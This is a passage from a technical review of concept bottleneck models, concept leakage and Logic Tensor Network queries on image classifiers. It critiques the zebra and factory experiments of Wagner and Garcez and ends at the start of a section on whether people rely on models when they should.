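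### Remembering corrections and choosing what to ask

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory so that a correction made on one picture can be reused on similar ones. The memory stores the correction with the model's internal activations for that picture. When a new picture produces activations close enough to a stored set, the model applies the stored correction automatically.

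They filled the memory with simulated corrections to bird photographs and tested it on blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the same photographs. The memory raised accuracy from 64.8 to 69.1 per cent, while fine-tuning the network on the same corrections raised it to 74.7 per cent. Fine-tuning also did better on a set of coloured digits with a misleading colour cue (88.1 per cent against 74.9), but the memory did better on a set where one digit was rare. The memory's main advantage is that a user can inspect its entries and delete a bad one. Removing a bad correction is much harder once fine-tuning has changed the network's weights.

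People can't check 112 concepts for every picture, so a model should ask about the ones that matter. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares random choice with a simple policy of asking about the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. This policy can choose questions whose answers barely change the score. If "long tail" has a probability of 0.5 but a weight of 0.1, the answer can move the score by only 0.05. If "striped" has a probability of 0.8 and a weight of 4, learning that the animal has no stripes lowers the score by 3.2. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore selects concepts by how strongly the model's prediction responds to them, within a limit on the number of questions. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the concepts from coarse to fine, and the person works down the list until the prediction is right. This assumes that the person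 can recognise the right prediction, so they may not need the model.

All these policies rely on the person being right. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples of a person's answers so that it learned to hand over a concept only where the person was more likely to be correct than the model. For one photograph of a sparrow, it handed over five of the 112 concepts, some of them partly hidden by grass or the bird's pose. Across the bird data, however, handing over concepts brought no advantage with human errors simulated from the annotators' recorded uncertainty.

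### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a joint model has to tell zebras from tigers, in equal numbers, with "striped" as its only concept. Both animals are striped, so a classifier using the true concept labels could not exceed 50 per cent accuracy. But g can output 0.95 for zebras and 0.75 for tigers. Both values count as "striped", so the concept predictions look perfect, and f can separate the animals by checking whether the value exceeds 0.85. Training favours this arrangement because it adds an average of 0.17 to the concept loss but reduces the loss on the answer by up to ln 2, or 0.69.

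A person looks at a tiger whose value for "striped" is 0.75, sees that it is certainly striped, and sets the value to 1. This changes the answer from "tiger" to "zebra". The person was right about the stripes, but the correction erased the information that f was using to tell the two animals apart.

Something similar happened in one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, trained with λ = 0.01. Its concept values were less accurate, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that standard bottlenecks can make more errors after several corrections. The hidden information can be unrelated to the concept's name. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to predict "male" encodes the name of a basketball team in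 the concept "young".

Researchers measure leakage in several ways:

- **Surplus accuracy.** *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) subtracts the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the true concepts from the model's actual accuracy. For the zebras and tigers, this is 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points.
- **Irrelevant concepts.** *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer. It trains one classifier on their predicted values and another on their true values. If the predicted values work better, they contain something extra.
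- **Intervention score.** *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) corrects every concept and measures how far the model's accuracy falls short of that of an f trained on true concepts.

The intervention score can miss leakage. With all its concepts corrected, the zebra-and-tiger model classifies every animal as a zebra and is right half the time. An f trained on the true labels would do no better, so the score is zero. *Leakage and Interpretability* therefore treats poor performance after corrections as proof of leakage, but does not take good performance to rule it out.

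### Removing the leak or making it harmless

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. Zebras and tigers then both have the value 1, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent, the most the concept allows. A less strict option is to penalise extra information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) used such a penalty and found that accuracy on birds rose steadily with each group of corrected concepts.

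GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022, address leakage from unfamiliar inputs. If a model has learned concepts only for the digits 4 and 5, its concept values for other digits can still reveal whether those digits are odd or even. A GlanceNet learns both to classify its input and to reconstruct it from the concept values, and it rejects inputs that fit none of the classes it knows. This prevents it from using concept values where they have no agreed meaning. However, the designer has to train a second network for the reconstruction, and the model gives no answer for inputs it rejects.

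Concept embedding models let each concept carry more information. For every concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the picture, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and passes on the mixture

p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

where p is the predicted probability of the concept. A correction sets p to 1 or 0. The list v⁺ still comes from the picture, so a tiger's "striped" list can differ from a zebra's, and the correction no longer erases the difference. Random corrections during training teach f to respond to them. These models can remain accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete, but "striped" no longer has one fixed meaning for f. On the bird data, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that they gained less from correct concept values than a standard bottleneck did.

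Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck classified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. Adding 500 unlabelled activations as a side channel raised this to 73.3 per cent and barely changed how well the model predicted the concepts. To keep the expanded model responsive to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five activations with the largest weights for a species were the same as in the independent bottleneck, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that the two models use concepts similarly. This comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, which could still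 decide the answer.

Correcting only some concepts can also make a model worse, even if correcting all of them would improve it. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models with side channels on sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. Yet in 91 per cent of the orders, the average loss at some point was higher than before the first correction. The side channel stays fixed while the concepts change, so f can receive combinations that did not occur in training. A further penalty on corrections that increase the loss reduced the share of such orders to 51 per cent and made the average worst increase more than ten times smaller. Even without this penalty, the increases were small (0.005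 on average), but correcting three concepts and then stopping is not guaranteed to help.

### Concepts from pretrained models

Labelling every training picture with every concept takes a lot of work. Label-free bottlenecks take the concepts from pretrained models instead. In the original version, a language model proposes concepts for each class, CLIP scores how well each one matches each picture, and a new layer on top of an existing network learns to reproduce the scores. A linear f with few non-zero weights then computes the answer. Lee and colleagues describe variants that draw the concepts from a knowledge base or a list of common English words.

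The user can still trace and repair individual errors. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model labels a picture "barbershop" because it assigns a high value to the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contains no such sign. Setting that value to zero corrects the label.

Using CLIP reduces the need for labels, but the concept values are only as reliable as CLIP, which may score a concept highly because it suits the class, whether or not the picture shows it. CLIP may also not recognise concepts from specialised fields. The values are similarity scores with no natural "true" setting, so someone who wants to add a missing concept has to choose a number for it. According to *Chat-CBM* (2025), these models typically use hundreds or even thousands of concepts, which makes direct correction by a person nearly infeasible.

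### When to build concepts in and when to probe

Building the concepts in makes sense when the model has not been trained yet, experts agree on a short list of concepts, and labels for them are affordable. It also gives more accurate concept values. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on an ordinary network got 9.3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, against 3.4 per cent or less for the bottleneck models. For logical queries, the bottleneck's concept outputs can ground the predicates directly, without separate probes. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) likewise compare the predicates in neurosymbolic systems to a concept bottleneck.

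Before committing to a bottleneck, the designer should check that the concepts are sufficient to predict the answer. To do this, the designer can train a classifier on the concept labels alone, using a sample of labeled examples, and compare it with an ordinary network trained on the raw inputs. If the two are about equally accurate, an independent bottleneck with yes-or-no values is the safest choice, because it leaves little room for leakage. If the classifier is much less accurate, the designer can add concepts or a side channel. With a side channel, the concepts no longer fully determine the answer, so the designer should test the effect of correcting one, two or three concepts as well as all of them.

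Probing is better when a network already exists and is too costly to replace, when the listed concepts are not enough to produce the answer, or when the user wants to ask about a concept nobody thought of before training. With a probe, the user has to test separately whether the network uses the concept. A bottleneck makes that test easier because the user can change a concept value and watch the answer. However, g can still mistake a pasture for a horse, so a bottleneck's concepts need the same checks as a probe's.

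## Asking the network questions in logic

A concept probe gives one truth value for one concept in one picture. To find out whether a classifier treats striped, horse-like animals as zebras, the user has to combine three values for each picture and then combine the results over many pictures. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) provide the arithmetic for both steps. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) proposed the framework in *Logic Tensor Networks*, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) defined it fully in a longer paper with the same main title. LTN is still in use. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) lists applications in image interpretation, recommendation and medicine, and several attempts to combine LTN with large language models.

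LTN normally trains a network on data and rules together. Wagner and Garcez instead apply it to a network that is already trained, so a query only runs the network forwards and doesn't change its weights.

### Turning a formula into a number

LTN starts by grounding every symbol. The name of a single picture stands for the numbers that make it up, and a variable stands for a finite list of examples. If x stands for 3,000 pictures, stripe(x) is a list of 3,000 truth values.

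The connectives work on these lists entry by entry. For two truth values a and b, the usual choices are:

- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a and b" is ab
- "a or b" is a + b − ab
- "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab

The last of these, the Reichenbach implication, follows from the others if one treats "if a then b" as "not a, or b". It can also be written as 1 − a(1 − b). The subtracted term, a(1 − b), is large only when the condition holds and the conclusion does not.

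A quantifier then reduces the list to one number. For "every", LTN uses a generalised mean of the errors, where the error of a truth value aᵢ is 1 − aᵢ:

∀: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

For "at least one", it uses a generalised mean of the truth values themselves:

∃: ( (1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

The user chooses p, which is at least 1. At p = 1 both formulas give the plain mean, so "every" and "at least one" get the same value. As p grows, the formula for "every" approaches the lowest value in the list, and the formula for "at least one" approaches the highest.

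Here is the query "everything horse-like and striped is a zebra" on three invented pictures:

| Picture | equid | stripe | zebra | equid ∧ stripe | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Plain horse | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Striped donkey | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The rule's truth value is 0.77 with p = 1, 0.66 with p = 2, and 0.48 with p = 10. The minimum is 0.42. All four numbers come from the same network and the same pictures, so a truth value means little without the value of p.

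A formula with two variables produces a table of truth values, one for each pair of objects. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) work through an example with two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. A network assigns 0.9 to the first object being a chair, 0.95 to the second being part of it, and 0.5 and 0.1 to the second being a cushion and an armrest. For this pair the rule has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.62, and for the other three pairs it is close to 1. They multiply the four values, which gives 0.61. The mean of errors with p = 2 would give 0.81.

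If one variable lists pictures and another lists their labels, the user wants to pair each picture only with its own label. LTN has a "diagonal" quantifier that does this by matching the two lists in order, so users can write ordinary labelled training data as a formula.

### Why products and means

Fuzzy logic, the branch of logic with truth values between 0 and 1, offers many other operators. For "and", one could take the smaller of the two values a and b, or use the Łukasiewicz operator, which gives a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For an animal with 0.9 for "equid" and 0.8 for "stripe", the minimum gives 0.8, the product 0.72 and Łukasiewicz 0.7. None of these is obviously wrong as a measure of truth, but the differences matter in training, because gradient descent can increase a formula's truth value only if small changes in the values of its parts affect it.

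The minimum depends only on the smaller of its two inputs, so raising 0.9 to 0.95 in this example has no effect. The Łukasiewicz operator is worse when both values are low, since it stays at 0 until they add up to more than 1. Its version of "every" is nearly useless for learning. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that for n pictures, it has a non-zero gradient on only 1/n! of all possible inputs, which is about one in 3.6 million for ten pictures.

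Taking the minimum over a whole collection has a different fault. Suppose the rule is that all ravens are black, but one raven has been painted red. If the network correctly recognises the red raven, the minimum applies the entire correction to that one correct answer. A mean spreads the correction over all the pictures. With p = 2, the mean of errors equals 1 minus the root-mean-square error, a standard statistical measure that gives large errors extra weight without ignoring the rest.

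Products and means also cause problems at truth values of exactly 0 or 1, where some gradients vanish and others grow without limit. Badreddine and colleagues avoid this by moving the inputs slightly away from those values. For example, they replace a with (1 − ε)a + ε, where ε is a very small positive number.

The choice of operators isn't settled even for training. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) favours the product-based "or" and the Reichenbach implication, but finds that the most effective version of "every" is the sum of the logarithms of the truth values. That sum ranges from minus infinity to 0, so it can serve as a training signal but not as a truth value. van Krieken and colleagues got their largest improvements from mixtures of operators that break the usual laws of logic.

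These operators were chosen for training, and they have side effects when someone uses them to question a network. "If it is a zebra, it is a zebra" should always be true, but for a picture with a zebra value of 0.5 it gets 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The distortion is worse for rules with long conditions. If three concepts each have a value of 0.6 and the conclusion is false, a rule has a value of 0.40 with one of the concepts in its condition, 0.64 with two, and 0.78 with three. Adding concepts makes the rule look truer, though the network's answer is equally wrong in all three cases.

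### The zebra queries

Wagner and Garcez queried GoogLeNet through the concept probes they fitted to it. Wagner used the product operators, the Reichenbach implication and p = 2. The rule ∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x) had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet pictures. Wagner and Garcez conclude that the network classifies any striped, horse-like object as a zebra.

Wagner's comparison of truth values with TCAV scores across nine layers used a much smaller and more uniform set of 30 zebra pictures. The "if" part of the rule "if it is a zebra, it has stripes" holds for almost all of them, provided that the network recognises the animals. The rule's truth value is then little more than the average output of the stripe probe, so its steadiness from layer to layer doesn't show how the probes behave on other animals.

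The collection of 3,000 pictures raises the opposite problem, since most photographs don't show a striped, horse-like animal at all.

### Truth by default

When the condition of an implication has the value 0, the formula 1 − a + ab gives 1 whatever the conclusion, which logicians call vacuous truth. A photograph of a teapot therefore fully satisfies the rule about striped, horse-like animals. The philosopher Carl Hempel drew attention to a related oddity in 1945. If "all ravens are black" means the same as "everything that is not black is not a raven", a white shoe seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. In an LTN query, the shoe does count in the rule's favour, because it adds a 1 to the average.

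Take ten pictures, nine of which show no striped equid. The tenth does, and the network fails to label it a zebra. The network has therefore broken the rule in the only case that tests it. The truth value depends on how the user combines the ten results, and on how many irrelevant pictures there are:

| Method | 10 pictures | 100 pictures | 3,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9997 |
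| Mean of truth values, p = 2 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |
| Mean of errors, p = 2 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Relevant pictures only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, using the mean of errors gives 0.98 for 2,999 irrelevant pictures and one complete failure. Wagner and Garcez obtained the same figure for GoogLeNet.

GoogLeNet distinguishes 1,000 classes, including "zebra", so a sample of 3,000 ImageNet pictures drawn evenly across the classes would contain about three zebras. If the network mislabelled all three and every other picture were irrelevant, the rule would still score 0.97. Weak probe outputs could also explain the whole gap between 0.98 and 1. If each irrelevant picture had a value of 0.14 for both "equid" and "stripe", the condition would have a value of 0.02 and the rule a value of 0.98.

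Wagner and Garcez do not report how many of the 3,000 pictures showed striped, horse-like animals. The figure of 0.98 would be good evidence for their conclusion if several hundred did, but close to worthless if only three did.

An easy check is to query the opposite conclusion as well. Suppose a sample of 3,000 contains three zebras and the network labels all of them correctly. "Striped equids are zebras" then scores 1, and "striped equids are not zebras" scores 0.97. When two contradictory rules both score high, the condition is too rare for either score to be informative. This example also undermines Wagner's proposed definition, under which a network "proves" a formula if the formula's truth value exceeds a threshold of at least 0.5, because the network would prove both rules.

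Low values are easier to interpret, because pictures that don't meet a rule's condition can only raise its truth value. In another experiment, Wagner used 2,000 ImageNet pictures to test how CLIP represents factories. "If there are machines, concrete and boxes, it is a factory" scored 0.97, and "if it is a factory, there are boxes" scored 0.46. The second value must reflect many pictures that count as factories but have no detectable boxes. By the same reasoning, the quagga rule's initial value of 0.09 means that nearly every picture in the test must have met its condition. Either Wagner and Garcez tested that rule on a different collection, or their 3,000 pictures were far from a random sample.

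### Which mean did they use?

The number of exceptions that a score of 0.98 allows depends heavily on the formula for "every". Among 3,000 pictures, the plain mean allows 60 complete failures. With p = 2, the mean of truth values allows 119, and the mean of errors allows only one.

The published descriptions leave some doubt about which of these applies. In their March 2021 paper on fairness, Wagner and Garcez define "every" as the generalised mean and print the formula for the mean of truth values, which LTN uses for "at least one". They later write that the generalised mean converges to the minimum as p grows, but the formula they print converges to the maximum. For the ten pictures above, raising p from 1 to 5 increases the printed formula's value from 0.90 to 0.98, while the value based on the mean of errors falls from 0.90 to 0.37. If the software followed the printed formula, a user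 who raised p to make a fairness rule stricter would make it more lenient.

The printed formula is probably a slip. Wagner's thesis of January 2022 gives both means with the correct limits and uses the mean of errors for "every" unless otherwise stated. But its description of the zebra experiment specifies only "generalised mean with p=2", and the 2024 paper doesn't give a value of p. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check which formula the code uses before comparing numbers.

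### Guarded quantifiers

Badreddine and colleagues remedy vacuous truth with guarded quantifiers, which select the examples that meet a condition and average over only those. The user asks "for every picture that shows a striped equid, is it a zebra?" instead of "for every picture, if it shows a striped equid, is it a zebra?" The two forms are equivalent in textbook logic but can have different truth values in LTN.

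In their own example, three objects have the values 0, 1 and 1 for the condition and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for the conclusion. With a plain mean, the implication scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83. The guarded version leaves out the first object and scores (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. In the three-picture example of the zebra, the horse and the donkey, a guard that requires equid ∧ stripe to exceed 0.5 removes the plain horse, which lowers the score at p = 2 from 0.66 to 0.43.

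Wagner describes guarded queries in the thesis and uses the same idea in the fairness experiments, comparing men and women within one risk group, but Wagner and Garcez used the unguarded implication for the zebra rule. Rinaldi and Serafini's 2026 version of the language keeps guards and extends them to structured data, so that a rule about a video can be limited to pairs of consecutive frames.

A guard must give a yes or no, but a probe gives a number, so the user has to choose a cut-off. Weighting each picture by the truth value of the condition instead would let many weak values add up. Three thousand pictures at 0.02 have a total weight of 60, which would far outweigh three real zebras.

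Errors in the probes can do the same even with a cut-off. Suppose the equid and stripe probes are each right 85 per cent of the time, the lowest accuracy Wagner accepts, and err independently. Among 2,997 pictures with neither stripes nor horses, about 67 would wrongly pass both tests. The guarded query would then mostly cover pictures that the probes had misclassified. Labels from human annotators make a better guard if the collection has them. Otherwise, the user should check the selected pictures, which is feasible when there are only 70.

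If no picture passes the guard, LTN returns 1 for "every" and 0 for "at least one", so the user needs to know how many pictures passed as well as the truth value.

Unlike a guard, a restriction inside the formula doesn't exclude irrelevant pictures. Wagner considers the query ¬A → B ("whatever is not A is B") in a collection that also contains things that are neither. To keep the query to the relevant cases, Wagner recommends (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A → B, but this still counts the irrelevant pictures as successes. The formula is also true in classical logic whatever A and B are, since anything that is A or B but not A has to be B. Its value falls below 1 only where the network's outputs are indecisive. For example, it is 0.81 when A and B are both 0.5. A high score therefore gives almost no information about what the network has learned.

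### Rules that hold because the conclusion always does

An implication is also true wherever its conclusion is true, even with a guard. A network that labelled every picture "zebra" would therefore get a perfect score on the guarded rule. To detect this, the user also has to ask the reverse question, whether everything the network labels "zebra" is striped and horse-like, using the label as the guard.

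One of Wagner's experiments shows such a failure. The network had to learn who is an ancestor of whom among 17 people, from 22 facts about parents and a set of general rules. After the first round of training, the knowledge base had a truth value of 1. The network had found every true ancestor relation, but only 43 per cent of the relations it predicted were correct. Rules such as "a parent is an ancestor" can't prevent this, because they are also satisfied when too many people are marked as ancestors. After three more rounds with additional rules, 84 per cent of the predicted relations were correct, but the truth value had dropped to 0.945.

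In a related test, the network had to learn which classes in a taxonomy of 24 were subclasses of others. At first, 44 per cent of its assertions were correct, which Wagner attributes to a lack of negative statements. Adding them raised the figure to 100 per cent, although the network then missed 7 per cent of the true relations. In both tests, a perfect or near-perfect truth value would not have reliably indicated whether the network had learned the intended relation.

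### Truth values are not probabilities

The 0.98 is not the probability that the rule is true. Some systems, such as DeepProbLog, do calculate probabilities like this. In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies the probabilities of individual facts, and a logic program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that make a query true.

Suppose the network classifies two handwritten digits. It gives the first a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 3. The digits add up to 8 if they are 3 and 5 or 5 and 3, so the probability of that sum is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. LTN's "or" gives 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.02 ≈ 0.73, because it subtracts an overlap that cannot occur. The difference is small here but can be larger. If "zebra" has a value of 0.7, "zebra or not zebra" has a probability of 1 but an LTN truth value of 0.79.

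Probabilities and truth values differ most for "every". If each of 3,000 pictures independently has a 0.99 chance of obeying a rule, the chance that none breaks it is about one in ten trillion, but LTN gives the rule a truth value of 0.99. The truth value measures how nearly the rule holds on average. For photographs, where exceptions are normal, this is usually more useful than the probability that the rule holds without exception.

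LTN also takes less computation than exact probabilistic reasoning. It evaluates a formula once for each picture, or once for each combination of pictures if the formula has several variables. Exact probabilistic reasoning may have to cover every combination of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Marra and colleagues note that the general problem is #P-hard, a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution, though approximations can reduce the computation needed.

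Using probabilities does not solve the problem of rare conditions, because the probability that a picture "is not a striped equid, or is a zebra" is high for almost any photograph. The solution is again to consider only the relevant cases, by asking for the conditional probability of "zebra" given "striped equid".

### From the pictures tested to all possible cases

Even a guarded query covers only the pictures in the collection. If the collection is large, the user may evaluate the formula on a random batch, and van Krieken and colleagues point out that different batches then give different truth values. The number of relevant pictures also limits what the user can infer about new ones. If the network labels 300 striped equids correctly, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate is still about 1 per cent. With only three pictures, all labelled correctly, the limit is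 63 per cent. Both figures assume that new pictures come from the same source. If the collection contains no quaggas, the query doesn't measure how the network treats them.

A statement follows from a knowledge base only if it is true under every grounding that makes the knowledge base true, and a trained network is one such grounding. If the only rule is that every animal is a zebra or a horse, one network can satisfy it by classifying every animal as a zebra, and another by classifying every animal as a horse. In the first network, "every animal is a zebra" has a truth value of 1, but it doesn't follow from the rule. Badreddine and colleagues therefore test a conclusion by searching for a grounding that satisfies the knowledge base and makes the conclusion false. In one of their examples, this captures logical consequence better than querying a single trained network.

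That test is useful for checking what a set of rules implies, for instance before adding them to the training. It doesn't show how a particular classifier behaves, because the counterexample may be a network that nobody uses. The practical way to extend a query about one classifier beyond the existing collection is to gather pictures of the cases that matter, including rare ones, and run the guarded query on them.

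## Judging a model from its concept explanations

Wagner and Garcez promise that concept explanations will help people evaluate what AI systems can do. Evaluating a model can mean finding out how often it is right, whether it is right for acceptable reasons, or where it will fail next. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another, and each requires a different query.

### Accuracy, reasons and future failures

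Suppose a classifier has to tell wolves from huskies, but has learned to label any animal on snow a wolf. The user tests it on 100 photographs:

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 40 | 10 |
| Huskies | 10 | 40 |

The classifier labels 80 of them correctly, which the user can find out with only the correct labels. The statements "every wolf gets the label 'wolf'" and "every husky gets the label 'husky'" both score 0.8 with a plain mean, without a concept probe.

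To examine the classifier's reasons, the user relates the label to a concept. The statement "Everything labelled 'wolf' is on snow" has a truth value of 1 for this classifier, but would have only 0.8 for one that recognised the animals perfectly. The difference is a good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on snow, but the user still has to check, for instance by painting the snow out of the images. Someone who knows the subject also has to decide whether snow is an acceptable reason, because the truth value doesn't measure that.

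To predict failures, the user looks at combinations that are rare in the collection. The statement "Every husky on snow gets the label 'husky'" scores 0, based on ten pictures. How much this matters depends on where the classifier will be used. At a sled-dog kennel where 90 of 100 huskies stand on snow, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 80 to 10 per cent.

### One picture or a whole collection

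*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation local if it concerns a single decision and global if it summarises the logic of a whole model. For Wagner and Garcez, a local explanation is the set of truth values for one picture, and a global one is the value of a formula over a collection of pictures, so it describes the model only on those pictures.

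A local explanation of one misclassified husky might give "snow" a value of 0.95 and "wolf" 0.90. This could draw the user's attention to the snow, but the same picture may also contain pine trees and a grey coat, and the user can only tell which of these caused the error by comparing other pictures. A global value covers the whole collection but can hide what the failures have in common. In the example, a score of 0.8 for "every husky gets the label 'husky'" doesn't show that all ten failures are on snow, which the user finds out only by splitting the collection.

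Wagner argues that fuzzy logic keeps local and global explanations consistent with each other. This is true arithmetically, since the global value is calculated from the local ones, but a reason that fits one picture may not fit the next. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) tests for this by randomly splitting the pictures that show the same behaviour, such as one kind of misclassification, into two halves and comparing the most frequent explanations in each. If the top three are snow, pines and grey coat in one half, and snow, grey coat and pointed ears in the other, the halves share two of the four distinct explanations and the score is 0.5. A score near 0 means the explanations depend on the sample, but a score near 1 is less conclusive because both halves can share the same misleading background.

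### The husky and the factory

The wolf example comes from a demonstration of LIME, a 2016 explanation method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. LIME hides different patches of a picture, records how the model's output changes, and highlights the patches that contribute most to the label. Wagner repeated the demonstration with logical queries. The classifier used features from Google's Inception network and was trained on 80 hand-picked photographs in which the wolves stood on snow and the huskies did not. Wagner then fitted a snow probe with 25 landscape pictures and queried the classifier on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that included huskies and other dogs. The queries linked the label "wolf" to snow across the collection, and for one husky on snow, the local values showed both "snow" and "wolf".

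Wagner's explanation is easier to read than LIME's, which leaves the viewer to work out that the highlighted patches are snow. However, Wagner knew about the snow, having put it there, and built a probe for it. Using LIME doesn't require that knowledge. LIME also tests how the output changes when the picture is altered, while the queries show only that the label and the snow occur together. Huskies look more like wolves than most dogs do, and probably appear on snow more often, so the label could depend partly on the animal. A query comparing huskies on snow with huskies on grass would help separate the effect of the snow from that of the animal.

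Wagner concedes that the user has to specify the behaviour to be tested, and suggests using a method like LIME to form a suspicion and logical queries to check it across a collection. This division of labour makes sense, and it gives the queries a more modest role than revealing how a model works.

Wagner's other test uses a benchmark for "truly explainable" AI that Doran, Schulz and Besold proposed in 2018. They objected that most explanation methods leave the reasoning to the viewer, so people with different background knowledge reach different conclusions about the same model. They wanted the system itself to supply a line of reasoning in terms people understand. In their example, a system finds objects such as machines and boxes in a picture and combines them with background knowledge to conclude that the picture shows a factory.

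Wagner tried to reproduce this by querying CLIP about factories, using probes for machines, concrete, boxes and factories fitted to 100 pictures of each. The rule "If it is a factory, there are machines" scored 0.92, and the same rule scored 0.86 for concrete and 0.46 for boxes. Wagner concludes that boxes matter least to the model, and that the method exceeds the benchmark because users can also send corrections back.

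The explanation has the form that Doran and colleagues asked for, but the deduction takes place in the user's formula, not in the model. The value for "factory" comes from another probe on the same activations, and nothing in the system calculates it from the values for "machines" or "concrete". If someone set the value for "machines" to zero, the value for "factory" would stay the same. Wagner's reading of the scores is also hard to follow. The score of 0.92 is supposed to show that the model does not use machines as a shortcut, yet in the zebra example a high score for the same kind of rule was a sign that stripes were important.

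Wagner reports no participants in either test. The thesis cites Ribeiro and colleagues' finding that people stopped trusting the husky classifier after seeing LIME's explanation, but does not examine whether logical explanations have the same effect.

### Can people predict the model's answers?

Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them is a poor test, because an explanation can be clear and wrong. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes a stricter test of understanding, which is whether people can predict a model's answers on inputs they have not seen.

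Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this test in *VisionLogic* with 465 people recruited online. Participants studied pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for new pictures without any explanation. During the study phase, one group saw no explanations, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. A third group saw concepts from ACE and a fourth saw concepts from CRAFT, two established methods that search a network for recurring visual patterns without a list of concept names. The last group saw explanations from VisionLogic, the researchers' own method, which finds a few internal features that are enough to produce the model's answer. It then blurs parts of the picture until each feature switches off, and highlights the parts responsible.

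The scores below are average accuracies divided by that of the group without explanations, so 1.00 means no benefit:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf (a biased model) | Otter or beaver (cues that are hard to spot) | Kit fox or red fox (the model's failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

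People given VisionLogic's explanations correctly predicted 91 per cent of the model's answers on huskies and wolves by the last session, against 70 per cent for people given no explanations. This is the best evidence so far that concept explanations can help people recognise a biased model. On otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains over ACE and CRAFT but not over having no explanation. No method helped on the fox task, which tested whether people could understand the model's failures. This is discouraging, because a user who wants to know where a model will fail next faces much the same task.

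VisionLogic's success does not guarantee that logical queries will succeed, because its explanations are highlighted pictures and it tests each highlighted region by blurring it. ACE and CRAFT also produce recognisable concepts, but they gave little or no benefit.

An earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is closer to the method of Wagner and Garcez because it used named concepts. It asked 125 people to mark which concepts they saw in a picture. A formula then used the marked concepts to score each of four possible scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead.

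| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Model's answer predicted correctly | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants did barely better with concepts than with examples, and took longer. The researchers had chosen only pictures for which the correct concepts led to the model's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. Participants lost more than a third of the marks through mistakes about what was in the pictures. Most preferred between 8 and 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend 32 as an upper limit. The zebra rules use only two or three, but a user who asks fifty such questions still has many concepts to judge.

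### Do people rely on the model when they should?

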